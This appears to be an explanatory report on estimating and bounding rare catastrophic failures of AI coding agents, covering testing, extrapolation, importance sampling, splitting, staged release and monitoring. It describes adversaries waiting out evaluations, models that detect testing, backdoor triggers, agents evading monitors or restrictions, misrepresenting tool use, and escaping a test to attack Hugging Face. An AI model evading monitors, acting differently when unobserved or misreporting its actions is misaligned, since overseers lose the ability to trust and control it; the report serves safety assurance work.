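A test also cannot reveal an attacker who waits for the agent to pass it before acting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker of this kind who can alter something the agent relies on, such as the results of its tools. During the test, the evaluator sees exactly what it would see if there were no attacker, so it is just as likely to approve the agent, however long or well designed the test is.

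Suppose an agent without an attacker passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and the attack then raises the failure rate from p to v over H unmonitored episodes. The expected number of extra failures is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

This formula doesn't include the number of test episodes. A stricter test reduces the harm only if it also rejects more agents that nobody is attacking.

Singh tried this in simulations. In one, language models planned the movements of several robots, and an episode failed if the plans brought the robots too close together. Three episodes without a failure were enough for approval. The attacker then began suppressing collision warnings, and 34 of the next 36 episodes failed. The test was very lenient, since it was meant to rule out only failure rates of 88% or more. Singh stresses that this is not a proposed safety standard, but the formula also applies to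 strict tests.

The second simulation used a banking agent, which passed all 48 of its tests. Singh then continued each test twice, once with an attack and once without, adding four tasks each time. The agent broke a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it. The remaining task without the attack timed out. If that task is counted as a failure, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra failures per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

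An attacker can infer that the test is over without being told. Singh had a language model control the attack and gave it only an unreliable signal, which read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterwards. The model's average estimate of the chance that the test had ended was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. The model caused 2.07 failures per run, compared with 1.41 for a model that received random signals. This difference is less certain, because it could be zero if the runs with unclear outcomes are counted in the least favourable way.

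This is consistent with the statistical guarantee of Singh's test, which covers only the agent's behaviour during the test. It is a mistake to extend the guarantee to what happens afterwards. The result also depends on an attacker who can stay completely hidden, find out about the approval and keep access after it. A developer can try to remove that access or continue to monitor the agent.

In Singh's simulation, a monitor that could withdraw approval reduced failures from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Part of the reduction came from stopping the agent early, since the agent did only about 12 of the 24 tasks on average. A monitor that withdraws approval only after several failures is also too late if the first failure is a catastrophe, so the coding agent's monitor would have to detect precursors.

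### How much evidence survives an update

A new model strictly resets the count of clean episodes, just as a fix during a test does. The old results still count for something if the developer can show that the new version fails at most k times as often as the old one. If both tests were clean, the upper bound for the new version is about

3 / (new episodes + old episodes / k).

If k = 10, the 110 million old episodes count as 11 million new ones, so the developer needs another 99 million new episodes. If k has no upper limit, the old episodes don't reduce the number of new ones needed.

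Comparing the two versions on milder failures gives some idea of k. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that k is below 1 for that kind of behaviour, but catastrophic failures could have different causes and become more common even as this misbehaviour becomes rarer.

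An update can also make an agent worse in some respects even if most of its test results hold steady. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's results did, but according to OpenAI's report, as quoted by thezvi, the model was easier to talk out of its restrictions than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that it had partly fixed the first problem.

If the coding agent's new model is harder to monitor, the safeguards may miss more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous attempts, even if the agent makes no more of them than before. The developer would have to repeat its staged attempts with the new model.

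Smaller changes can also affect many episodes. A change to the agent's standing instructions affects every episode. Huo and colleagues note that tool descriptions influence how agents reason, so adding a tool could change even the episodes that don't use it.

If the developer can show that episodes that don't use the tool stay the same, it needs new evidence only for those that do. Suppose the agent uses the tool in 2% of episodes, and the developer reserves a tenth of its allowed attempts for them. The attempt rate in those episodes can then be as high as 1 in 7.3 million, which takes about 22 million clean episodes with the tool to show. The old evidence has to show that attempts in the other 98% of episodes stay within the remaining nine tenths. If the tool also gives the agent access to a payment system, the developer has to revise its estimate of how often a missed attempt causes a catastrophe.

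A developer that releases a new model each month and repeats the full test for each one would need 1.3 billion test episodes a year, more than a third of the coding agent's yearly volume. It will therefore be tempted to treat most updates as minor. But OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence that gave it confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A developer could limit this temptation by deciding in advance which changes require a full test, such as any new model or any tool that gives the agent access to a new kind of system.

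## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

A plain test records only whether each episode failed. An episode in which the coding agent nearly wiped a hospital's records counts the same as one in which it fixed a spelling mistake, so the developer needs 110 million failure-free episodes to show that dangerous attempts are rare enough. Several statistical methods get more information from each episode. In favourable cases they need thousands of times fewer episodes, but each depends on an assumption that plain testing doesn't need.

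### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

A model can answer the same query differently on different runs. Jones and colleagues define a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that a single run produces a particular bad behaviour. For an agent, the equivalent is the chance that a given task ends in a dangerous attempt. This chance is often tiny but not zero, so it can distinguish a risky task from a safe one even if neither failed in the test.

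The method needs a sample of queries from the same mix as real use and an elicitation probability p for each. It converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, and one half scores 0.37. The developer takes the ten highest scores and estimates, for each, the share S of all queries that would score higher. For the top score among 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000. The developer then fits a straight line,

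log S = aψ + b,

and extends it to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

Suppose the coding agent's developer tests 1,000 tasks. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the others in the top ten lie on a line between them. The exponent therefore shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, between the top 1 in 100 tasks and the top 1 in 1,000. A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of tasks.

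| Number of different tasks | Forecast chance of failure on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 3.65 billion (a year of use) | 1 in 2 |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 tasks once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast for a year of use includes a task on which the agent fails about half the time.

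Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their test and deployment sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. For the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, which is the measure closest to a risk ceiling, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

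These averages include some very large errors. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true risk in 34% of cases, which is much better than the baseline's 72% but would be a high error rate for a safety case.

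### When the line points too low

Extending the line assumes that it stays straight far beyond the data. This is one of two assumptions that *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines in detail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that methods of this kind use only the few most extreme observations and depend on a shape parameter, which describes how heavy the tail of a distribution is. Assuming a straight line means setting that parameter to zero. If the tail is heavier than that, the forecast will be too low.

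The other assumption is that the test includes the riskiest kinds of task. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the coding agent's tasks involves an unusual backup system, on which the agent fails half the time. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of including none of these, and nobody could infer that they exist from a line through the other tasks. A year of use would include 36,500 of these tasks.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. They illustrated a large error with a case in which the forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

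Their remedy is to train the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the model for the difference between the forecast and actual scores. The penalty can only push the model's risk scores down, so the model can't become predictable by becoming more dangerous. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold for a simple agent crossing a grid with rare traps. But the training set has to contain some of the rare, risky tasks, so the remedy probably protects less against kinds of task that nobody has thought of.

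The method may also save less testing than it seems to. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model in one pass. A developer can't do this for an episode of 100 actions that depends on what the agent's tools return, so they would have to run each task many times. In the example above, measuring the tenth riskiest task's probability to within 10% would take about 100 million runs, nearly as many as the whole plain test. Extrapolation would therefore reduce the testing needed for agents mainly when the agent fails fairly often on the riskiest test tasks, say once in a hundred runs.

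Jones and colleagues studied single responses and multiple-choice questions, with deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. But a year of the coding agent's use is 3.65 million times larger than a test of 1,000 tasks. Jones and colleagues also leave uncertainty ranges for their forecasts to future work, so their method produces an estimate rather than an upper bound.

### Testing a deliberately unsafe version

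Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. The developer tests an alternative version of the model that fails more often, and gives each failure a weight. If the original model would produce the same output with a hundredth of the alternative's probability, the failure counts as a hundredth of a failure. For k outputs from the alternative version, the estimated failure rate of the original is

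(1/k) × [w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ], with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the alternative assign to output xᵢ, and hᵢ is 1 if that output is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million runs. Plain sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, because that precision requires about 100 failures. Now suppose an alternative version fails in 10% of its runs and produces every kind of failure 100,000 times as often as the original. Each failure is then weighted by 1/100,000, and about 900 runs give the same precision.

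The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the alternative version is chosen. Suppose one in ten of the original model's failures is a reckless deletion and the rest are break-ins. An alternative version deletes things recklessly in 10% of its runs but breaks in during only one run in a billion. In 900 runs, the developer sees about 90 deletions, each with a weight of 1 in a million, and almost certainly no break-ins. The estimate is 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate. The calculated standard error is still 10%, so the developer can't detect the mistake from the results.

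This estimator is still unbiased. About once in a million such tests, a break-in would occur, and its weight of 900 would raise the estimated failure rate to about 100%. These rare high estimates balance the low ones, but a developer that runs the test once will almost certainly get a low one. Hilton (2025) warns of this problem in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on his work at the Alignment Research Center. The alternative has to produce many failures, and it also has to cover all kinds of failure rather than concentrate on a few.

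In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the unsafe version of the model by steering. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference between the two, and add a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original partway through the response. They choose these settings using a tenth of the test queries.

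They tested five openly available models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. When they sent each request to Llama-3.1-8B once, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sent each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Estimates from 1,000 runs of the steered version mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain runs. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

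That saving is far below the 100,000-fold saving in the toy case, partly because the failures were more common. The check left out requests for which 10,000 plain runs had produced no harmful response, so it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. One estimate in the results, 5 in a trillion, is too low for anyone to verify by plain sampling.

An estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the risk from similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so nearly every original question had versions in both groups.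 This made the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new questions.

### Why long episodes are harder to reweight

All of these experiments used single responses. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations but leave testing it to future work. In that formula, the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The same would hold for an agent's actions, because the probabilities of tool results cancel out as long as both versions work in the same environment.

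Multiplying the weights of many actions gives episodes very uneven weights. Suppose the weights for one action average 1 and have a variance of 0.1, and different actions are independent. Over 100 actions, the square of an episode's weight then averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A million episodes would be only as informative as about 73 equally weighted ones, because a handful would dominate the estimate. Avoiding this would require an unsafe version that behaves almost exactly like the original except at the few points where a dangerous attempt begins, so a developer would need a good idea of where those points are.

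Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that causing severe failures on purpose may be dangerous. Unlike an unsafe chatbot, which produces harmful text, an unsafe version of the coding agent tries to break into computer systems. Even unsteered agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, so the developer would need much stronger isolation than it uses for ordinary tests.

Importance sampling gives an estimate with a standard error, which a safety case could use if the developer can argue that the unsafe version covers every important kind of failure. The developer can also get a bound without this argument by using the unmodified agent in half of the n test episodes. Every kind of failure is then at least half as common in the test as it would be with the unmodified agent alone, so a kind that never appears has a rate of at most about 6/n, at 95% confidence. This is twice the bound from n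 episodes that all use the unmodified agent, so the method doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to bound the rate of unknown kinds of failure.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failure. The developer makes a number of runs, sets a first level that, say, only the top tenth reach, and discards the rest. It copies the remaining runs, varies the copies at random while keeping them above the level, and sets a second level that a tenth of these reach. It continues until the runs reach actual failure. The estimated probability is the product of the shares:

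P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

If each share is one tenth, an event with a probability of 1 in a million takes six stages. With 5,400 independent runs at each stage, or about 32,000 in total, the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision. For an event ten times rarer, the total would rise to about 44,000 runs with a seventh stage, and to a billion with plain sampling. In practice, the copies resemble one another, so the staged method needs more runs than these figures suggest.

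Splitting saves tests only if the score rises gradually on the way to failure, because the method discards the runs that look safest. If the coding agent sometimes deletes a database without any earlier sign of trouble, splitting may discard runs that would have ended that way.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use splitting to estimate how often a small language model, given random text, ranks one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The score is the chosen token's lead over the most likely other token, so it is negative until the event happens. Changing one word of the text can make this score jump, so they vary the model's internal activity near its last layer instead of the text.

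They tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An earlier project had counted how often each token came first in about 4 billion random samples, so they could compare their estimates with measured rates. The measured rates for the rarest tokens are unreliable, because a 1-in-a-billion event appears only about four times in that many samples.

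Importance sampling that searched for suitable input text often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Splitting avoided most of these failures, and its estimates were centred closest to the true values, but they were far too low for some tokens. The third method, quadratic logit decomposition, divides the internal activity from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, so n runs produce n² artificial examples. It tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

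Parulekar and Liu show that the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it erred on the high side. A developer worried about catastrophes should also prefer overestimates, but a method that tends to overestimate on small models may not do so on a large one.

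Parulekar and Liu's splitting method also samples internal activity from a fitted distribution rather than from the model's real activity. The distribution can fit poorly in the tail, and some extreme states may not correspond to any possible text. They therefore describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting on large commercial models without access to their internals. They vary the prompt and score each response by its length or repetitiveness. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate the probability of severely overlong responses, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens, so the results apply to those artificial prompts and, as they note, do not estimate how common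 the behaviour is in real use. Length is an unusually convenient score because every response has a length, and a long response is a partial step towards a very long one.

### Splitting an agent's episode

Both papers study single outputs, but splitting might suit agent episodes better, because an agent often has to pass through several stages before it can cause a catastrophe. The developer can save a simulated environment at one stage and restart it from there many times.

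Suppose the coding agent obtains administrator passwords it doesn't need in 1 of 1,000 episodes. It then enters a hospital's live system in 1 of 1,000 continuations, and makes a dangerous attempt in 1 of 36.5 of those cases. The product is the tolerable rate of 1 in 36.5 million. In 30,000 episodes, the developer would see the agent obtain the passwords about 30 times. The developer could restart the agent 1,000 times from each of those points, expect about 30 entries into hospital systems, and then restart from those entries to measure how often a dangerous attempt follows. The first two stages take 60,000 runs, compared with 110 million episodes for the plain test.

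However, all 30,000 continuations begin from the same 30 situations. If the most dangerous situation occurs only 1 time in 100, the developer has a 74% chance of missing it, no matter how many times it restarts from the others. The calculation also covers only attempts that pass through these stages, so it leaves out an agent that already has administrator access because its user gave it the passwords. The developer could calculate a separate upper bound for each stage and multiply them, but the result would apply only to the routes to catastrophe that the developer had listed.

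### Looking inside the model

Every method described so far depends on encountering failures, or at least situations close to them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such methods can't be enough for the worst cases. There are too many possible inputs to search, and users may search harder than the developer's testers did. An intelligent model with harmful goals might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

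Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in newspaper articles, but the model might notice that other details don't fit. A cryptographic trigger would be harder to test for. A model could contain a rule that makes it misbehave only on inputs whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is a long string of zeros. Testers could easily check whether a given input has this property, but they may have no efficient way to find an input that does. Random inputs would almost never trigger this rule, but someone who knew a suitable input could trigger it repeatedly.

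Someone who could examine the model's internals might find the rule without finding an input that triggers it. Suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is active in 1 of 100 episodes and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which no test could measure. But if one cause activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. Wrongly assuming independence here is the same error as multiplying the miss rates of safeguards that fail together.

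The Alignment Research Center's basic method tracks probabilities through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a description of the likely inputs, such as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It then calculates the Gaussian that best fits the activity after the first layer, uses that to calculate the next one, and so on. A second neural network at the end classifies the model's action as catastrophic or not, and the last distribution gives the probability of catastrophe. The Center acknowledges that it does not yet know how to build a reliable classifier for this. The Gaussian that fits best overall also describes typical behaviour and may fit rare events poorly.

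The estimate may not have to be precise, because one that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 could still distinguish a well-meaning model from a deceptive one. According to the Alignment Research Center, a well-meaning model is extremely unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophe by accident, while a deceptive model would sometimes mistake a test for real use and attempt one. This argument works for deliberate harm but not for the coding agent's accidents, because a careless deletion doesn't require a complicated plan.

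So far, these methods work only on simple networks. Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared several methods on models with up to four layers, giving each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Quadratic logit decomposition, their best method based on internals, did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. This result seems to conflict with the zero estimates that Parulekar and Liu found for importance sampling, partly because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which removed the zeros. A developer couldn't make this adjustment, because it wouldn't know the true probabilities.

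The Center has since moved to studying networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to account for. Parulekar and Liu report that the method in its 2026 paper on wide random networks beat sampling in some cases, including on rare events. The Center conjectures that a method based on a network's structure can match random sampling on any quantity, although someone may first have to point out the relevant structure. Hilton said in his talk that nobody had shown this for realistic language models. When a listener asked about catastrophes that involve many interactions, he agreed that the methods would have to cover a model's repeated outputs and any programs it runs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

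The coding agent's developer can't use any of this today to estimate the agent's failure rate. But the developer could look inside the model for features that become active before a dangerous attempt, and use them as the score for splitting.

### Turning an estimate into a bound

An estimate of 1 in 50 million would seem to put the coding agent under its limit of one attempt per 36.5 million episodes. To use that estimate in a safety case, the developer has to show how wrong its estimation method can be. One way is to try the method on milder failures that are common enough to count. For example, the developer could estimate the rates of 59 unrelated kinds of minor failure from small tests, then measure those rates in much larger tests. If none of the 59 estimates was more than ten times too low, then by the rule of three, the chance of such an error is at most about 5%, at 95% confidence.

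The developer could then multiply its estimates by ten and treat the results as rough upper bounds. An agent would need an estimate of 1 in 365 million or lower to meet the limit, so one estimated at 1 in 50 million would fail. This method assumes that minor failures are a good guide to dangerous attempts, which they may not be.

A developer needs less supporting evidence to act on a high estimate than to rely on a low one. Suppose splitting or importance sampling produces real dangerous attempts and puts their rate at 1 in 100,000. The developer can replay those attempts, and the agent would be within its limit only if the estimate were more than 300 times too high. That would be reason enough to delay the launch and fix the agent. A low estimate might only mean that the method missed the tasks on which the agent fails.

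## Releasing in stages and learning from use

A developer that can't show its agent is safe enough at full scale can start with fewer episodes. A small release carries less risk than a large one, and real users bring tasks that no tester thought of. If the release goes well, the developer has a longer clean record and can allow more use. How quickly the developer can expand use depends mostly on which events it counts.

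### How large the next stage can be

After n clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. At that rate, the next m episodes would cause 3m/n catastrophes on average. To keep this number below R, the developer needs

m ≤ nR/3.

With 100 million clean episodes and an R of 1 in 100, the next stage can have about 333,000 episodes, which the coding agent at full scale would finish in 48 minutes. If they are all clean too, the developer has a third of a percent more evidence, and the following stage can be about 1,100 episodes larger. Doubling the evidence this way takes about 208 clean stages.

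Each stage allows another 0.01 expected catastrophes, so 208 stages allow about 2.1. The coding agent's ceiling covers a whole year, so the first stage alone would use it up. Expanding from 100 million clean episodes to the 1.1 trillion that the full deployment needs would take about 2,800 stages, which together allow 28 expected catastrophes. Smaller stages wouldn't lower the total, which stays close to three times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the evidence grows.

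The agent's true rate of catastrophic actions may be far below the upper bound, in which case the stages would probably harm nobody. But the developer doesn't know that when it approves the stages.

### Confidence from past safe operation

A developer can justify larger stages if it has good reason to think that a catastrophe is impossible. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem, using self-driving vehicles as its example. It calculates how much further operation a clean safety record supports, given the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, and calls this amount the confidence horizon.

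The horizon is k times the length of past operation, where k depends on the assessor's initial confidence and on the certainty required that nothing will go wrong. The coding agent's ceiling corresponds to 99% confidence in a year without a catastrophe. The table converts Bishop and colleagues' values of k for that level into stage sizes.

| Initial confidence that a catastrophe is impossible | Largest next stage after 100 million clean episodes |
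|---|---|
| Not used (rule of three) | 333,000 |
| 53% | 4 million |
| 86% | 20 million |
| 93% | 50 million |
| 96% | 100 million |
| 98% | 300 million |

An initial confidence of 53% is enough to allow a stage 12 times larger than the rule of three does. But for a stage as large as the whole past record, the developer needs an initial confidence of 96%, so the clean episodes add only the last three percentage points.

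Growing use also shortens the horizon in calendar time. With constant use and a k of 5, one clean year supports the next five. If the developer adds vehicles at a steady rate, the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period, or about a year and five months.

Bishop and colleagues think the no-fault assumption is plausible for something like a driverless crane in a factory, where a simple monitor can prevent every accident. They don't expect it to hold for cars on public roads, but an assessor can instead claim that the cars' accident rate is very low, which works for a short trial. In their example, a decision maker is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the trial will have none. This gives a k of 3, so the trial can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months then support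 another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

A coding agent with broad internet access is much more like the car than the crane. Its developer could probably justify high initial confidence only for a restricted version, such as one that works on copies of code and can't reach any live system.

The initial confidence can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can fail, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. A single catastrophe would disprove the no-fault assumption, and the method would then not support any further operation. The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, which would not hold if the agent were updated. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that lets assessors keep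 some of the old evidence after a change if they can argue that the change was an improvement.

A very long clean record can even reduce confidence in a stated bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this can happen when an assessor suspects that runs are not independent, because thousands of clean runs may only show that the runs resemble each other. The effect disappears if the assessor gives some weight to the possibility that the software has no faults.

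### Expanding on the evidence of precursors

A dangerous attempt that a safeguard stops is a precursor. It harms nobody, so the developer can accept a few per stage. If the developer accepts three, the rule m ≤ nR/3 becomes m ≤ n, so each stage can be as large as the whole record before it.

| | Counting catastrophes | Counting dangerous attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events accepted per stage | 0.01 | 3 |
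| Next stage after 100 million clean episodes | 333,000 | 100 million |
| Stages needed to double the evidence | 208 | 1 |
| Catastrophes allowed while doubling it | 2.1 | 0.0003 |

The last figure uses the factors assumed earlier for the coding agent, under which one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards and causes a catastrophe. A developer that starts with 1 million clean test episodes would have 256 million after eight clean stages, well above the 110 million it needs. The eight stages allow 0.0024 expected catastrophes and the year's other 3.4 billion episodes allow another 0.004, so the total is within the ceiling of 0.01.

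Checking the results after every stage doesn't weaken the 95% confidence, provided that the sequence of stages ends the first time the agent attempts a catastrophic action. Whatever the agent's true rate of attempts, there is at most a 5% chance that it will make no attempts for long enough that the upper bound drops below that rate.

This plan works only if the figure of 1 in 10,000 is right. If 1 attempt in 100 led to a catastrophe, the same eight stages would allow 0.24 expected catastrophes, 24 times the yearly ceiling.

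### Is the ratio of precursors to catastrophes stable?

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that out of 330 similar accidents, typically 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety researchers have argued about such ratios ever since. If the ratios were stable, a developer could calculate the rate of severe events by counting the minor ones.

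Aviation provides some support for the general idea. Airlines have to report severe incidents as well as accidents so that experts can analyse them, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades this system has operated. This suggests that incidents and accidents share causes, since fixing the causes of incidents seems to prevent accidents. But aircraft also improved in other ways, and the fall in accidents doesn't show that the ratio of incidents to accidents stays the same.

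A well-known counterexample is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people. Managers had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them did little to prevent an explosion. The coding agent's developer could make the same mistake if it counted wrong refunds as precursors of wiped hospital records. An attempt to delete hospital records that fails only because the database is locked is a much better precursor.

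For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues call the link between near misses and actual safety the major open concern. There is even less evidence on this link for AI agents. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. Each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, appeared in less than 1% of traffic, and the most severe kinds, such as sabotage, did not appear. If there were 30 million runs and one lesser kind appeared in 0.5% of them, that would be 150,000 precursors with no sabotage. By the rule of three, at most 1 in 50,000 of these precursors would turn into sabotage.

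That ratio would be far too high for the coding agent. If precursors occur once per 100,000 episodes, its ceiling allows only one catastrophe per 3.65 million precursors. Showing this by counting would take about 11 million precursors without a catastrophe, or 300 years of deployment. Counting precursors therefore doesn't get around the earlier limit on testing, and the developer has to support the ratio with other evidence, such as how often the safeguards miss staged attempts.

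A ratio can also drift when people change how they count. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft that uses machine learning to find its way while taxiing. A safeguard must switch this system off if the aircraft strays too far. If the operator later lets it stray further, the paper still counts failures against the original limit. In one of its numerical examples, the estimated risk then exceeds the target even though there may have been no harm yet. The coding agent's developer should likewise keep counting unrequested access to passwords as a precursor, even if its staff have come to see it as normal.

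### What monitoring adds to the count

In real use, a developer may review only some of the episodes. If it reviews a random share q of them with a sensitivity of s, n episodes without a detected attempt are worth

n × q × s

fully observed ones. This formula treats monitoring purely as measurement. If the monitor also blocks attempts, that effect belongs in the safeguards' miss rate.

OpenAI's monitoring system provides real values for q. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first screen a model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer examines whatever they flag plus a random 5% of the rest. The reviewer also examines all of the company's internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs, without prior screening. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI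 takes the 5% sample because it doesn't yet know whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the classifiers never flag a particular kind, q for that kind is 5%.

If the coding agent's reviewer sees every episode and detects 80% of attempts, the developer needs about 138 million episodes instead of 110 million, which takes 14 days at full scale. If the same reviewer sees only 5% of episodes, the developer needs 2.75 billion, which takes 275 days. Each attempt found in the 5% sample represents about 25 actual attempts, so the developer shouldn't treat it as an isolated event.

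It is harder to find s. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor detected every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is good evidence that the monitor detects the kinds of incident employees notice, but the comparison can't reveal incidents that both would miss.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to the attack, so the replay is a weak test of how well the monitors would catch something new. In July, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the evaluations where the attack began, so q in the formula was zero.

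According to OpenAI, safeguards that block actions also limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. If a safeguard stops the coding agent's first suspicious command, the developer can't tell whether the agent would have wiped the database or corrected itself. A cautious developer would count every blocked command as an attempted catastrophic action.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

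Records from one stage can help the developer predict what will happen in the next. OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier deployment, removes details that identify users, deletes the old model's response and has the new model write its own. This tests the new model on tasks in the same proportions as in recent use, which is very hard to achieve when testers write the tasks themselves.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI studied kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Among those its older tests covered, replaying these conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which used prompts chosen for their difficulty. Replay's median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5,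 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search for information. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimates that an exact match would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

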